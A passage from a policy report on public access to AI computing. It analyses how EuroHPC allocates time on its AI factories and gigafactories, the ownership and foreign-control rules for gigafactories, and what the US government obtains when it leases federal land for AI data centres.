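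The count covers all of EuroHPC's supercomputers and includes conventional scientific simulations as well as AI. It does not separate companies from universities or include rejected applications, so readers cannot use it to calculate the success rate or the share that went to SMEs. Both figures are needed to judge whether free access reaches the small companies it is meant for.

There is better evidence that the EU's public supercomputers can train useful models. Lemke and Schneider describe TildeOpen LLM, a language model with more than 30 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), whose developers used the LUMI and JUPITER supercomputers. They also cite a 70-billion-parameter model that Swiss researchers trained on Alps, a machine in Lugano with 10,752 Nvidia chips. Alps is not a EuroHPC AI factory, but some of those factories have comparable hardware. The largest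 commercial models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

Lemke and Schneider concluded that AI factories suit research better than business. Of the 13 factories they examined, 11 had a university or research institute in the consortium, while only slightly more than half had a partner from the private sector or one whose job was to support companies. They expected businesses to use the machines mainly for prototypes and for adapting existing models. Consortium membership is only indirect evidence of who uses the machines, since a university can run a machine that companies find useful. A stronger argument is that the awards are inflexible. A company whose product suddenly becomes popular needs more computing that day, and a fixed award for a few months on one machine cannot provide it.

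Gigafactories will have more computing time to give away. At €2 per H100-equivalent hour, the EU's Phase 1 purchase comes to about 100 million hours a year across all seven sites. Setting aside the planned share for ready-made services would leave about 56 million hours for people who want to build or train models. That is enough for roughly 1,100 awards a year at the maximum Fast Lane size, or a much smaller number of larger awards.

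### Ways to ration free time

EuroHPC uses merit review, queues and quotas together to ration computing time, because it can't ration by price when users pay nothing. Commercial cloud companies rely mainly on prices.

Merit review suits large awards, because experts can compare projects and turn down a weak one before it occupies thousands of chips. But the wait can be four to six months, long enough for an AI research question to go out of date. The expert panel for Large Scale access can decide in ten working days, though perhaps with a less thorough review. Review also favours applicants with proposal-writing skills and a record of similar work, both of which a new company with an unusual idea may lack.

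First come, first served is much cheaper to run than full expert review, which could cost more than the computing time itself for a small Playground award. It is also easy to understand, and it gives small companies an answer while they still need one. It works well while there is enough computing time for everybody, but when there isn't, a trivial project submitted early gets in ahead of an important one submitted late. EuroHPC already warns Playground applicants that high demand may make parts of some machines unavailable.

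Combining expert review with first-come, first-served allocation can still favour early proposals over better ones. In one call for AI projects, reviewers scored proposals out of five on each of three criteria (EuroHPC JU, 2024). A proposal needed at least three on each and ten in total. EuroHPC then gave time to those that passed, in order of arrival, until the hours for that deadline ran out. A proposal with a perfect 15 could therefore lose to one that scored 10 but arrived earlier. Ranking the proposals by score would have required no extra reviewing, since the reviewers had already scored them.

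Quotas can protect groups that would lose an open contest, such as small companies competing with national laboratories, but their effect depends on whether they are minimums or maximums. The 30% for industrial innovation in the 2025 policy was a maximum, so it limited companies' share without guaranteeing them any time. The gigafactory reserve for EU-funded projects does guarantee time. Under such a guarantee, machines can sit idle if the protected group has too few projects, and unused hours cannot be saved for later. EuroHPC could avoid most of this waste by releasing reserved hours to other users shortly before they expire.

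Unlike free access, prices give users a reason to ask only for what they need. Lemke and Schneider note that customers of a commercial cloud can pay to get past bottlenecks and capacity limits. A company that would lose a contract if it waited can pay more and start at once. But prices reflect what users can afford as well as how much they value the time. A university group whose results will benefit everyone but earn it nothing loses to a company with a moderately profitable product. Charging the full price would also defeat the purpose of buying public time, since anyone with enough money can already become a commercial customer.

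Different sizes of award should be handled differently. Small requests can go through a queue, with a yearly limit per applicant so that nobody splits a large project into many small ones. Large requests justify a ranked review with frequent deadlines. Charging is most useful for large companies that do not qualify for free time, and the money could buy more hours for those that do. EuroHPC's system is already fairly close to this for companies. University researchers are worse off, because they need peer review even for an AI project that a start-up could begin within days. However, EuroHPC gives them small amounts of time for testing and developing code about two weeks after a monthly deadline.

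### The competition for open frontier models

The regulation also allows much bigger awards. EuroHPC may hold an EU-wide open competition for European projects that develop "open-frontier AI models" and give the winners free computing time from the EU's share. States can add their own. In return, the models must be widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses across Europe. EuroHPC also has a Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which the grant-search site Granted AI mentions alongside the existing AI factory modes.

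The regulation defines neither "open" nor "frontier". "Open" could mean that a developer publishes a model's parameters, which lets others run, study and modify it. It could also include publishing the training data and code, which would let others check how the developer made the model. Or it could mean only that the developer offers the model as a free service. A free service would satisfy a ministry that wants a chatbot but would be of little use to a researcher who wants to examine the model's inner workings. The competition rules should at least require winners to publish the parameters, unless there is a specific safety reason not to.

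A frontier project could quickly use up the EU's time at a site. At €2 an hour, the EU's half of the Phase 1 purchase at a large site comes to 100 million H100-equivalent hours, of which the planned mix leaves 60 million for managed hardware and the development platform. A training run on all 40,000 chips would use those 60 million hours in about two months. If the host country added the same amount, the run could last four months, but other public users would then have no time of this kind at that site until the next phase or a change in the mix.

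EuroHPC will therefore have to choose between one very large model and many smaller projects. Companies and researchers across Europe could build on a single large model, and no small award would produce anything comparable. But the large model is riskier, because a failed run would waste years of public computing time and a successful model could soon fall behind new commercial ones. Teams can train useful open models on a fraction of a gigafactory, as TildeOpen and the Swiss model show. EuroHPC could take a middle course and support several projects of that size, which would spread the risk and leave computing time for others.

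### What the Governing Board has still to decide

The Governing Board has to turn Article 12b into detailed access rules before anyone can apply for the EU's gigafactory computing time. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* records that the board approved the model joint procurement agreement in a decision published on 1 June 2026, but the decisions published between late April and 18 June include no gigafactory access rules. In August, EuroHPC was still directing AI factory applicants to its December 2025 access policy, which predates the gigafactory regulation. The board may have adopted separate rules since then. If it hasn't, it still has time, because the first gigafactories will probably not open until 2028.

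The regulation leaves these matters to the board:

- the size of the reserve for EU-funded projects, and what happens to reserved hours that nobody uses
- how to divide the remaining time between companies, scientists and public administrations
- what eligible users outside the free groups will pay
- which projects count as strategic or security-related, and what special treatment they get
- when to hold a competition for open frontier models, and how open the winning models must be.

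Very large training runs also depend on the consortia, which promise only their best efforts to provide a single block of computing. This obligation applies only when EuroHPC or a state requests the block, so a research group must first persuade one of them to do so. That public authority must then agree with the operator on when the run can start and how many chips it can use. If the EU and the host country both want a large block at the same time, someone has to decide which goes first.

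## Who controls an EU gigafactory and its commercial customers

The consortium that builds a gigafactory also sells the computing time that the public has not bought, about nine-tenths of the total in Phase 1. It sets the prices, signs up customers and schedules their work. Public authorities can block some foreign customers and changes of ownership, and the operator must screen users on every part of the machine. But the largest customers, including American cloud companies, may run their part of a gigafactory outside the EU's sovereignty rules.

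### The companies that run a gigafactory

A consortium can be a group of companies bound by contract or a single company they create for the project. In the tender, EuroHPC JU said it prefers a single company, partly because that simplifies decisions and accountability. If the partners bid as a group, each is liable for the whole contract.

EuroHPC admits companies to a consortium if they are based in one of its Participating States, a country associated with the EU's research or digital programmes, any member of the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies), or a country with a Cooperation Agreement. The US is in the OECD, so an American company can join a consortium, invest in it and supply it. The rules are stricter for the coordinator and the hosting entity.

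| Role | What it does | Where it must be based | Who must control it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consortium | Finances, builds and runs the gigafactory, and sells the commercial time | The EU, though members can come from other eligible countries | No test for the consortium as a whole |
| Coordinator | Leads the consortium and signs the contracts with EuroHPC | The EU, including its headquarters | EU companies and EU nationals |
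| Hosting entity | Hosts and operates the machines | An EU country that belongs to EuroHPC | No ownership test in the regulation |
| EuroHPC | Selects the consortium and buys computing time for the EU and the states | Luxembourg | Its Governing Board |

The main safeguard against foreign control is the rule that a consortium's coordinator must be based and controlled in the EU. EuroHPC requires the coordinator to lead the technical, financial and operational work and not act "merely as an administrative intermediary". A British company such as Nscale can belong to the Nordic-Baltic consortium but cannot coordinate it.

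Foreign investors could own most of a gigafactory because the ownership test covers only the coordinator. When the consortium is a single company, either that company or one of its shareholders can be the coordinator. A European shareholder with a minority stake could fill the role if it has actual power to lead, which EuroHPC would have to check by reading the shareholders' agreement.

The hosting entity is another possible gap. EuroHPC requires the hosting entity's or the coordinator's staff to do the critical work inside the EU, and bans consortia from subcontracting core operations to companies based elsewhere. But a subsidiary in Dublin is based in the EU wherever its parent is. A bid that relied on an American company's subsidiary could lose points for its exposure to foreign law, but the ownership check would not exclude it.

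### How EuroHPC checks control

EuroHPC defines control as the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company, directly or through other companies, in law or in practice. The clearest case is majority ownership, which EuroHPC traces through every layer to the ultimate owners. It also adds foreign holdings together, so if an American fund owned 35% of a coordinator and a Canadian fund owned 20%, EuroHPC would count 55% as foreign-owned.

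A smaller stake can give control if it carries a veto or the right to appoint managers. A loan or a commercial contract can also give control, which could matter for anchor customers. A cloud company that rented 70% of a gigafactory might be able to dictate its decisions by threatening to leave, even if it owned no shares. EuroHPC will have to judge when a customer is large enough to have control.

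EuroHPC's tender is stricter than the regulation about which individuals may control a coordinator. The Council of the European Union's regulation allows control by people established in the EU, while the tender requires nationals of EU countries. An American entrepreneur living in Dublin could control a coordinator under the regulation but apparently not under the tender.

The coordinator declares its ownership when it bids. The EU's validation service, part of the Research Executive Agency, then assesses the declaration and can demand supporting documents at any time. EuroHPC rejects a coordinator that fails the test or cannot prove who owns it. The condition applies for the whole contract, so a coordinator that passes in 2027 could not keep its role if an American company bought it in 2029.

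Most of the other sovereignty requirements affect a bid's score. The criterion covering strategic autonomy and technological sovereignty is worth up to 60 of the 100 points for "potential impact". Potential impact makes up a fifth of the quality score, which makes up half of the final score. A perfect mark for sovereignty therefore adds 6 points out of 100 to a bid's final score, and the lowest passing mark, 35 out of 60, adds 3.5.

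A bidder can gain more points by planning a larger site than by improving a passing sovereignty score. Doubling the planned full size of a large gigafactory from 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents adds 5 points to the final score, while going from the lowest passing mark for sovereignty to a perfect one adds 2.5. The comparison is not exact, because data protection and security also count in some technical criteria. The public purchase does not grow with the site, so the consortium has to sell all the extra capacity commercially, which gives bidders a reason to look for the largest customers available.

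### The Public Governance Body

Each gigafactory will have its own Public Governance Body, made up of representatives of the European Commission and the Participating States that fund that site. In preliminary slides from June 2026, EuroHPC JU planned one representative for the Commission and one for each national authority that buys time. If only the host country pays, the body would have two members, and with equal votes neither could approve anything without the other. A country that buys time at a gigafactory abroad should also get a seat.

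The consortium needs the body's approval in advance for:

- an access agreement with an entity from a non-EU country that might raise concerns about the EU's strategic assets, interests, autonomy or security
- a substantial change in the gigafactory's legal structure, finances or control that affects the EU's or the states' interests, such as a new ultimate owner, the removal of critical assets from the EU or a major refinancing
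- a significant change in the gigafactory's strategic purpose.

The body will also regularly check what types of users have access and how the operator screens them. If it finds the screening too weak, the tender allows it to "suggest additional measures", but not impose them. According to EuroHPC's slides, it would also follow the project's finances and request information about planned changes of ownership or organisation.

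Outside the three matters on the list, the regulation protects the consortium's "management and operational autonomy". The body cannot set prices, choose chips or make the consortium serve a European start-up before an American bank. It also does not control the public's share of computing time, which belongs to EuroHPC's Governing Board and the states. The body could object to a gigafactory selling all its commercial time to one large European manufacturer only if the sale amounted to a change in strategic purpose or control.

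Its members may also hesitate to use their powers. The host government wants the investment and jobs, and every member represents a public buyer that needs the operator to stay in business. They can refuse a small foreign customer with little consequence, but refusing the customer whose contract supports the bank loans could close the facility.

### Audits, suppliers and disputes

Each year, the hosting entity must send EuroHPC's Governing Board data on the use of the EU's computing time, along with an audit report. The regulation does not clearly extend this duty to the commercial part of the machine. A useful audit would also cover the largest customer's share of capacity, the number of users from each country and the number of requests the operator refused. Without these figures, the Public Governance Body has to judge the screening largely from what the operator tells it.

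Suppliers can be members of a consortium, which creates a conflict of interest. A chip maker in a consortium would help choose the gigafactory's chips and would profit if its own were selected. It could also gain from a high price, because expensive chips raise the amount the EU may spend under its 17% cap. The regulation requires "enhanced conflict-of-interest safeguards" in these cases but leaves their content to the hosting agreement. An obvious safeguard would be to exclude the supplier from decisions about buying its own products.

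A consortium without a supplier among its members must choose its suppliers by fair, open and transparent criteria and consider supply chain security. The suppliers must meet the country conditions that apply to consortium members.

The hosting agreement, here the framework contract, must contain an arbitration clause. Despite its name, the clause sends disputes to the EU's courts, not to a private arbitrator. The General Court hears the case first, and the losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice. Both courts apply EU law, supplemented where necessary by the law of the country where the hosting entity is based.

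This keeps disputes between EuroHPC and a consortium out of foreign courts. The clause does not cover the consortium's contracts with commercial customers, because EuroHPC is not a party to them.

### How a customer's request moves through screening

Suppose a Canadian drug-discovery company, 30% owned by a state investment fund from a country outside the OECD, wants 2,000 accelerators for three months. The company applies to an American cloud company that has rented a large part of a gigafactory.

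Canada belongs to the OECD, so the applicant should pass the country test. The regulation applies the same country conditions to users from outside the EU as to consortium members. EuroHPC's slides summarised this as allowing users "only from like-minded countries", although the tender describes the gigafactories as open to users worldwide. Both descriptions can be true if anyone may apply and the operator rejects those from ineligible countries.

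The fund's stake is harder to deal with. The applicant is Canadian, but through the fund a foreign government has a large interest in it and might gain access to its results. The gigafactory's operator has to notice the stake, ask what rights it carries and decide whether it might raise concerns for the EU. If the operator sees no concerns, the company gets access to the chips and the Public Governance Body may never hear of the case. If it does see concerns, it must refer the agreement to the body and wait for a decision.

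The body can then approve the agreement or refuse it. In the tender, EuroHPC bases this step on the regulation and on Article I.18 of the model framework contract. The regulation sets no deadline for the decision, so a company that needs chips quickly may go elsewhere before the body has met. The regulation also gives a rejected customer no right of appeal.

| Step | What the EU rules require | What the operator decides |
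|---|---|---|
| Application | Screening of requests for all capacity | What applicants must disclose and prove |
| Country check | The same country conditions as for consortium members | How to verify where an applicant is based |
| Check on owners and purpose | A "robust" screening mechanism | How far to trace ownership and which warning signs to look for |
| Referral | Approval in advance for agreements that might raise concerns | Whether a particular agreement might raise concerns |
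| Decision | Approval or refusal by the Public Governance Body | Nothing: the operator has to wait for the answer |
| Use of the machine | Regular monitoring by the Public Governance Body | When to check a customer again |

The operator's most important decision is whether to refer a case, and the operator has a financial reason not to. EuroHPC scores bidders' screening plans before it awards the contracts, so it could reduce this conflict of interest by favouring plans that make some referrals automatic, such as when a foreign government holds more than a tenth of an applicant's shares. The operator would then have less to judge, and applicants would know in advance which cases take longer.

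Screening users is harder on an anchor customer's capacity, because the cloud company knows who they are but the gigafactory's operator does not. EuroHPC has ruled out any exception for this capacity, so the operator will need either the cloud company's customer records or a contract that requires the cloud company to do the checks and lets others inspect them. The operator will also have to decide who counts as a "final end-user". It can screen a company that rents 2,000 chips, but it cannot investigate each of the ten million people who might use a chatbot running on them. How customers use the chips needs to be checked separately from who they are.

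The cloud company's own contract may also need approval, because it is an access agreement with a foreign company and could plausibly affect the EU's autonomy. But the regulation refers to entities "from third countries" without defining "from", so the American company could argue that the rule does not apply if it signs through an Irish subsidiary.

Bidders negotiate with anchor customers before any Public Governance Body exists, because they have to show EuroHPC that they have customers. If the body later rejected one of these contracts, it would undo part of the business plan that won the tender. EuroHPC should therefore examine the main anchor contracts when it evaluates the bids.

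### The case for exempting anchor customers

EuroHPC requires a gigafactory's core systems to run under EU jurisdiction and to store their operational data, logs and metadata in the EU. Anchor customers are exempt and keep "operational autonomy" over the capacity they rent and the services they sell from it. They are also responsible for their own data, but the operator must still prevent leaks between these customers' part of the machine and the rest.

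The exemption's exact extent is uncertain. In its June slides on the framework contract, EuroHPC said contractors would keep all data in the EU, with no exception for anchor customers. The July tender includes the exception. If the signed contracts kept the June wording, an American cloud company could still choose its own software and customers but would have to process those customers' data in the EU.

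Revenue is the main argument for the exemption. At €2 per H100-equivalent hour, a customer that took half of a large site in Phase 1 would pay about €350 million a year, compared with €80 million from the EU and the host country together. A contract of that size would make it much easier to borrow for a site that will eventually cost €4–5 billion, and few European companies could sign one.

Open Future cites a Commission impact assessment that found data centre operators already often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts bring a faster return. If using a gigafactory meant rebuilding its service to meet European sovereignty rules, a cloud company could rent from an ordinary data centre nearby instead.

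Cloud companies also have experience that bidders may lack. EuroHPC requires a bidder to have built and operated an AI or data centre site of only 5 megawatts, while a large gigafactory at full size needs 150. EuroHPC expects specialised cloud providers to help gigafactories get started, particularly in Phase 1. A partner that has run sites as large as a gigafactory could prevent expensive mistakes, although a consortium could also hire that expertise without handing over part of the machine.

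### The case against

Open Future expects the anchor customers to include the American cloud companies that the EU wants to depend on less. If they do, the exemption works against the programme's purpose. EuroHPC had anticipated part of this objection. A gigafactory may start with a few large customers, but its consortium must present a "time-bound strategy" for reaching more of Europe's AI companies, researchers and public bodies. Long contracts could limit that strategy. If an American company holds a ten-year lease on half the machine, the consortium cannot offer that half to anyone else, and the lease would outlast the EU's own contract of six and a half years. The regulation puts no limit on one customer's share or on how long the exemption lasts.

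Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant or similar order can require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored abroad, for example in Germany. EU data-protection law restricts such transfers of personal data, so a provider may be unable to comply with both the order and EU law. The provider can challenge the order in a US court.

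Under the exemption, a European company that rents chips from an American cloud provider inside a gigafactory would therefore have much the same legal exposure as in that provider's other European data centres. But the company may wrongly assume that a service in a "sovereign" EU facility is beyond the reach of American courts. EuroHPC could require anchor customers to tell their users which protections do not apply.

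The core of the gigafactory is better protected. EuroHPC requires it to be immune from unauthorised access under non-EU laws, and American courts have less power over the data if the coordinator is European. They may still have some, because a European group with a lot of business in the US could come under pressure from courts there. Deutsche Telekom, one of the contenders in July, has a very large American subsidiary.

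One passage of the tender also seems weaker than intended. It protects data from the judicial and security demands of "ineligible" third countries, but the US is eligible because it is an OECD member, so the passage, read literally, would not cover American orders. The tender's language on foreign laws is broader and does cover them, and EuroHPC should make the contracts follow the broader wording.

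Technical measures can limit what data any provider is able to hand over. A customer can encrypt stored data and keep the key, but a normal AI chip has to work on unencrypted data. Some newer chips can also shield data from the operator during the calculation, which protects it better than a promise about where the servers are. The customer still has to trust the company that designed the chip.

### American chips and software

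A gigafactory would still depend on American technology even if all its customers were European. EuroHPC's list for comparing chip performance has eleven entries, all from Nvidia, AMD or Google. Bidders may propose other chips if they score them by the same method. EuroHPC encourages European designs by Phase 2 but does not require them. The letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm followed up on the EU–US trade deal, according to the launch announcement reproduced by CDE Almería. Stan's objection that the chips will still be American is therefore correct for Phase 1, and probably for longer.

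According to its June slides, EuroHPC planned to require contractors that buy US processors to comply with any American restrictions on how those processors are used. The US government could therefore affect who uses a gigafactory without having any claim on its data. If a US rule barred a customer, the operator would have to refuse that customer even if the Public Governance Body had approved them. This requirement is hard to reconcile with the tender's aim of shielding gigafactories from foreign law, but a consortium that rejected the American conditions might be unable to get advanced chips.

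Europe can change the software sooner than the chips. EuroHPC expects each gigafactory to be running European-controlled cloud and AI software, open-source as far as possible, within the fourth year after opening. This should make it easier to move work to another supplier's chips, because developers often depend on a chip maker's tools as much as on its chips. But a gigafactory that opens in late 2028 could wait until late 2032 to have this software running, when the first public purchase would have only about a year left.

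## What the US government gets for leasing federal land to AI data centres

In return for leasing federal land to developers of AI data centres, the US government has mostly asked for rent, environmental cleanup and spending on the power grid. Developers owe the government computing time only if they agree to provide it in the lease or a separate contract.

The most detailed public account of the terms is the Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025), which sought developers for land at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The department later turned down the proposals it received, so nobody signed a lease on these terms. The terms are still a useful guide to what the department wants, because its announcements about other sites give much less detail about the leases.

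### The power to lease

The Department of Energy's authority to lease land comes mainly from two laws. At Oak Ridge, it relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which lets it grant leases and easements to private companies. The Department of Energy Organization Act also lets it lease land that it doesn't need at nuclear facilities it is closing or converting. Congress added this power in the 1990s to help bring new employers to shrinking weapons sites. Rent under these leases can be below market value and can be paid in cash or in kind. The first term can last up to ten years, and the renewal can be longer if the Secretary of Energy finds that this serves national security or the public interest.

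Other federal agencies have less freedom to set the price. The armed forces must get at least fair market value for a lease, in cash or in kind. The Interior Department, which manages most federal land, works under a general policy of obtaining fair market value.

None of these laws requires an agency to obtain computing time. It is less clear whether the Department of Energy may accept computing time as rent. The law on closed nuclear facilities mentions protecting and maintaining the property as a form of payment, but that is very different from running AI models for scientists. At Oak Ridge, the department said it would accept payment in kind only where it had "statutory authority".

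### From choosing a site to clearing it

In 2025 the department listed 16 candidate sites, and on 24 July it chose four for solicitations: Idaho, Oak Ridge, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. Akers (2025), a department official, promised competition at all four in the presentation *Updates on AI/Data Centers and Advanced Reactors*. Portsmouth in Ohio, which has since become the largest project, was not among the four, although it was on the longer list, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants for former Ohio uranium*.

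The Oak Ridge request describes the stages that follow.

| Stage | What happens | Planned length |
|---|---|---|
| Solicitation | Companies propose a project, its financing and a rent | 2 months |
| Negotiation | The department and the chosen company agree on a term sheet, then a lease | 90 days, which the department can extend |
| Development | The company gets permits, raises money, designs the site and orders equipment | 6–18 months |
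| Construction | The company builds the data centre | 1–2 years |
| Operation | The company runs it or rents it out | At least 10 years, with possible renewals |
| Restoration | The company removes its buildings and restores the land | About 2 years |

The department can sign a conditional lease before it finishes its environmental review, but the company normally has to wait until the review is finished before breaking ground. The company takes the land as it is, pays for all utilities and site work, and has to show it can finance the whole project.

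The leaseholder must post a bond to cover the cost of clearing the site at the end of the lease. The government can keep some or all of the buildings without paying for them. This could eventually give the public a data centre, but its power and cooling systems would be old, and it probably wouldn't have useful chips.

### The terms at Oak Ridge

The Department of Energy offered about 245 acres in two places, with 95 acres beside Oak Ridge National Laboratory, home of the Frontier supercomputer, and the rest at a former uranium enrichment plant. The department set no rent and required bidders to propose payments for the development, construction and operating periods, supported by evidence from the local property market. The two most important criteria for judging bids were "Return to the Government" and the bidder's financial strength.

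Payment in kind could include shared infrastructure, space for government equipment in the private building, or ecological work elsewhere on the reservation. Bidders "may discuss" providing computing to the department or its affiliated researchers, but they didn't have to offer any. The project had to be viable without a government contract.

Offering computing time could still have helped a bid. The department said it might consider how much access to computing and power a project would give the site's own programmes. For the land beside the laboratory, it also wanted to find ways to meet the laboratory's computing needs from as early as October 2028. The department's negotiators could have cited these passages when asking for computing time, but the passages did not entitle the department to any.

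Federal loan rules could discourage developers from offering computing time as rent. The Department of Energy can lend up to 80% of the eligible cost of some energy projects, but a rule against "double benefit" bars loans for many projects that receive other federal support. Projects on federal land can qualify if the developer pays fair market value for the land entirely in cash and the money goes to the Treasury. A developer that paid part of its rent in computing time would fall outside this exception and could lose access to the loan. It would probably be safer for the government to buy the computing time separately at the normal commercial price, because the department does not usually count ordinary market transactions as federal support.

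The other terms give the department extensive control over who uses the land, and much less over what they compute.

| Subject | What the Oak Ridge request required |
|---|---|
| Ownership | Bidders had to be US companies with majority domestic ownership and control |
| Foreign influence | No companies on certain US security lists could take part, and the department could review foreign ties throughout the lease |
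| Changes in foreign ties | The company had to update its disclosures within 15 business days |
| Entry | Officials could enter at reasonable times, and at any time in an emergency |
| Transfer and subletting | Only with the department's written approval |
| Using the lease as security for a loan | Only with the department's written approval |
| Termination | On conditions to be set in the lease, including foreign-influence or security risks that the company could not sufficiently reduce |

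The right of entry is a landlord's right to inspect the property. The request contains nothing about access to computing logs, customer records or the models that tenants train. But bidders had to describe who would use the data centre and for how long, so the department would have known the main customers before it signed.

The published request includes only a title page for the draft ground lease. Sweetspot's *Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure and Energy Generation on DOE Land*, a machine-written summary on a procurement website, describes a draft that left the rent blank and let the department end the lease in a national emergency or if the laboratory's mission changed. It also reports that the department expected a lease of 20 to 30 years and planned to restrict foreign tenants. The summary does not mention computing time for the government, but it could easily have missed a clause.

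### What changed between the two executive orders

In January 2025, President Biden signed Executive Order 14141, *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). He told the Defense and Energy departments to each look for at least three sites where companies could build data centres able to train the most advanced models. Companies would compete for the leases, according to Gibson Dunn's *New Executive Order Outlines Program to Lease Federal Sites to Private AI* (2025). Biden wanted the data centres and the clean power plants serving them to be running by the end of 2027.

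President Trump revoked that order on 23 July 2025 and replaced it with Executive Order 14318, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The new order is meant to make federal land available quickly and shorten environmental reviews. It applies to AI data centres that need more than 100 megawatts of new power.

| Subject | Biden's order, January 2025 | Trump's order, July 2025 |
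|---|---|---|
| Electricity | New clean power to match the data centres' demand | No clean-power condition, and support for gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal equipment |
| Security | Stronger cyber, physical and supply-chain protection where companies develop powerful AI | No equivalent principle, though military leases must respect the base's security |
| Dangerous capabilities | Further work to evaluate and manage the risks of future models | No mention |
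| Competition | An open market in which small developers can compete | No mention |
| Workers and communities | High labour standards and consultation with affected communities | No mention |
| Cost of infrastructure | AI companies pay, without raising other customers' energy bills | Possible federal loans, grants, tax incentives and off-take agreements |
| Computing time for public bodies | Not among the five guiding principles | No mention |

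The clean-power condition had the clearest consequences. Biden's order required developers leasing the land to obtain enough new clean power to match their use hour by hour, according to PolicyRisk (2025), a website that summarises federal rules. Portsmouth's developer plans at least 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation, which would have counted as clean under the order only if the plants captured at least 90% of their carbon dioxide.

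Some of the other principles were kept elsewhere. At Oak Ridge, the Department of Energy required a security plan and continuing checks for foreign influence. Under the Trump administration's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, data centre developers are supposed to pay for the power and grid connections they need. But the Oak Ridge request contains no requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities and no provision for small AI developers to use the machines.

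Trump's order allows the government to support a data centre by agreeing to buy some of its output. If the government bought computing time, the arrangement would resemble the EU's off-take model and could give researchers access. However, the order presents these purchases as financial support for developers and does not specify what the government would do with what it bought.

### What happened at each site

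By late 2026, the projects had reached very different stages.

| Site | Developer | Planned data centre | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | SB Energy, with OpenAI as tenant | 10 gigawatts | First land leased, more to follow |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Brookfield, with NextEra supplying power | 1.8 gigawatts | Companies chosen in July 2026 |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Amentum | 1 gigawatt eventually | Chosen for negotiation |
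| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | None | None | Proposals turned down for now |
| Idaho | Not clear | Not clear | Solicitation in 2025, outcome unclear |

An SB Energy affiliate had leased about 189 acres of the former Portsmouth enrichment plant by April 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Environmental Site Assessment (ESA) of Batch 1 Leased Property* (2026). This was the first batch of a lease that will grow in phases. Most of the campus may be on private land. SB Energy's *Portsmouth Data Center*, a notice to the federal body that coordinates permits, describes a complex on about 2,700 acres of private land next to the government's site. If the 2,700 acres don't include the first batch, the government has supplied about 6.5% of the land so far.

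In August, OpenAI agreed to rent the data centre. Nvidia will be the only chip supplier and will guarantee up to $105 billion of payments to SB Energy, according to Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee*. The first capacity should open in 2028. Axios reports a 10-year lease for OpenAI, while Exchange Monitor's *Nvidia reaches agreement for DOE Portsmouth data site* quotes SB Energy as saying 20 years. A longer lease would make it harder to negotiate a public share later, because little capacity is available while one tenant leases the whole site.

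According to a Department of Energy (2026) fact sheet, SB Energy promised in return to pay for faster cleanup of the site, contribute $40 million to surrounding communities and cover $4.2 billion of new transmission infrastructure. It also promised to offer spare generating capacity to the grid and to reduce its demand or supply backup power in emergencies. The department did not state how much the company will pay in rent or for the cleanup. The transmission spending is the largest amount listed, but it is only partly a payment to the public because the campus itself needs much of that infrastructure.

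SB Energy would probably have failed the majority-ownership test at Oak Ridge because its parent company is Japanese. The department evidently did not apply that test the same way at Portsmouth. Japanese money is also funding the gas plants under a US–Japan trade agreement.

**Paducah.** The department invited offers in November 2025 for up to 700 acres of another former enrichment plant. In July 2026 it chose Brookfield, an investment company, to develop and run the data centre, and NextEra Energy to build the power supply. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts the private investment at more than $100 billion and gives 2031 as the expected completion date for construction. The power agreement still needed approval from Kentucky's utility regulator. The department had asked for ideas using advanced nuclear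 power, but the announced plan is for 2 gigawatts of gas generation and up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries.

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains nuclear weapons for the Department of Energy, chose the contractor Amentum for negotiations over the Savannah River site. w.media's *US DOE partners with Brookfield, NextEra on US$ 100 billion AI data* reports plans for a data centre that would have its own power supply and eventually reach 1 gigawatt.

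A Department of Energy spokesman said in August that the department was turning down the Oak Ridge proposals for now and would concentrate on completing leases at Portsmouth and Paducah, according to Hellbender Press' *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge* (2026). He gave no other reason and did not rule out data centres at Oak Ridge in future. The decision is a loss for public access because the department had linked the Oak Ridge land more closely to a laboratory's computing needs than its announcements linked Portsmouth or Paducah to research. The department's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* had advertised the Oak Ridge offer as "more than a ground lease".

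**Idaho.** The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) described a solicitation with the same development, construction and operating periods as at Oak Ridge. It is unclear whether the department has since chosen a developer. The Oak Ridge cleanup office's August statement about priorities mentioned only Portsmouth and Paducah, but that office does not manage the Idaho site.

More projects could go on military and Interior Department land. Trump told the Defense Department to lease suitable land competitively in ways that support its energy, workforce and mission needs. In October 2025, the Air Force invited companies to propose data centres at five bases. Trump's order lets the Interior Department offer sites for data centres. Biden had asked it to find land for the clean power plants that would serve them.

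None of these documents gives a public body the right to use a developer's machines:

- the Oak Ridge request for proposals
- the department's press release and fact sheet on Portsmouth from March 2026
- its environmental record for the first leased land at Portsmouth
- SB Energy's permitting notice
- the department's announcement about Paducah from July 2026.

The signed leases could still give the US government the right to computing time for its scientists, but the government would have had good reason to announce that.

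### Whether the government should ask for computing time

One argument for a public share is that even a small one would provide a useful amount of compute. At the ratio of chips to power that Epoch AI recorded at Stargate Abilene, Paducah's 1.8 gigawatts would run about 2.2 million H100-equivalents. A one per cent share would be roughly 22,000, almost as much as the EU and its partner countries would get from all seven gigafactories in Phase 1 at €2 an hour. At $2 an hour each, that share would be worth about $380 million a year.

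An ordinary land rent would pay for far less compute. If the 700 acres at Paducah are worth $50,000 each and the government charges 8% of their value a year, the annual rent would be $2.8 million, enough to run about 160 H100-equivalents. If the government supplied only land, it would have no commercial basis for demanding 1% of the machines.

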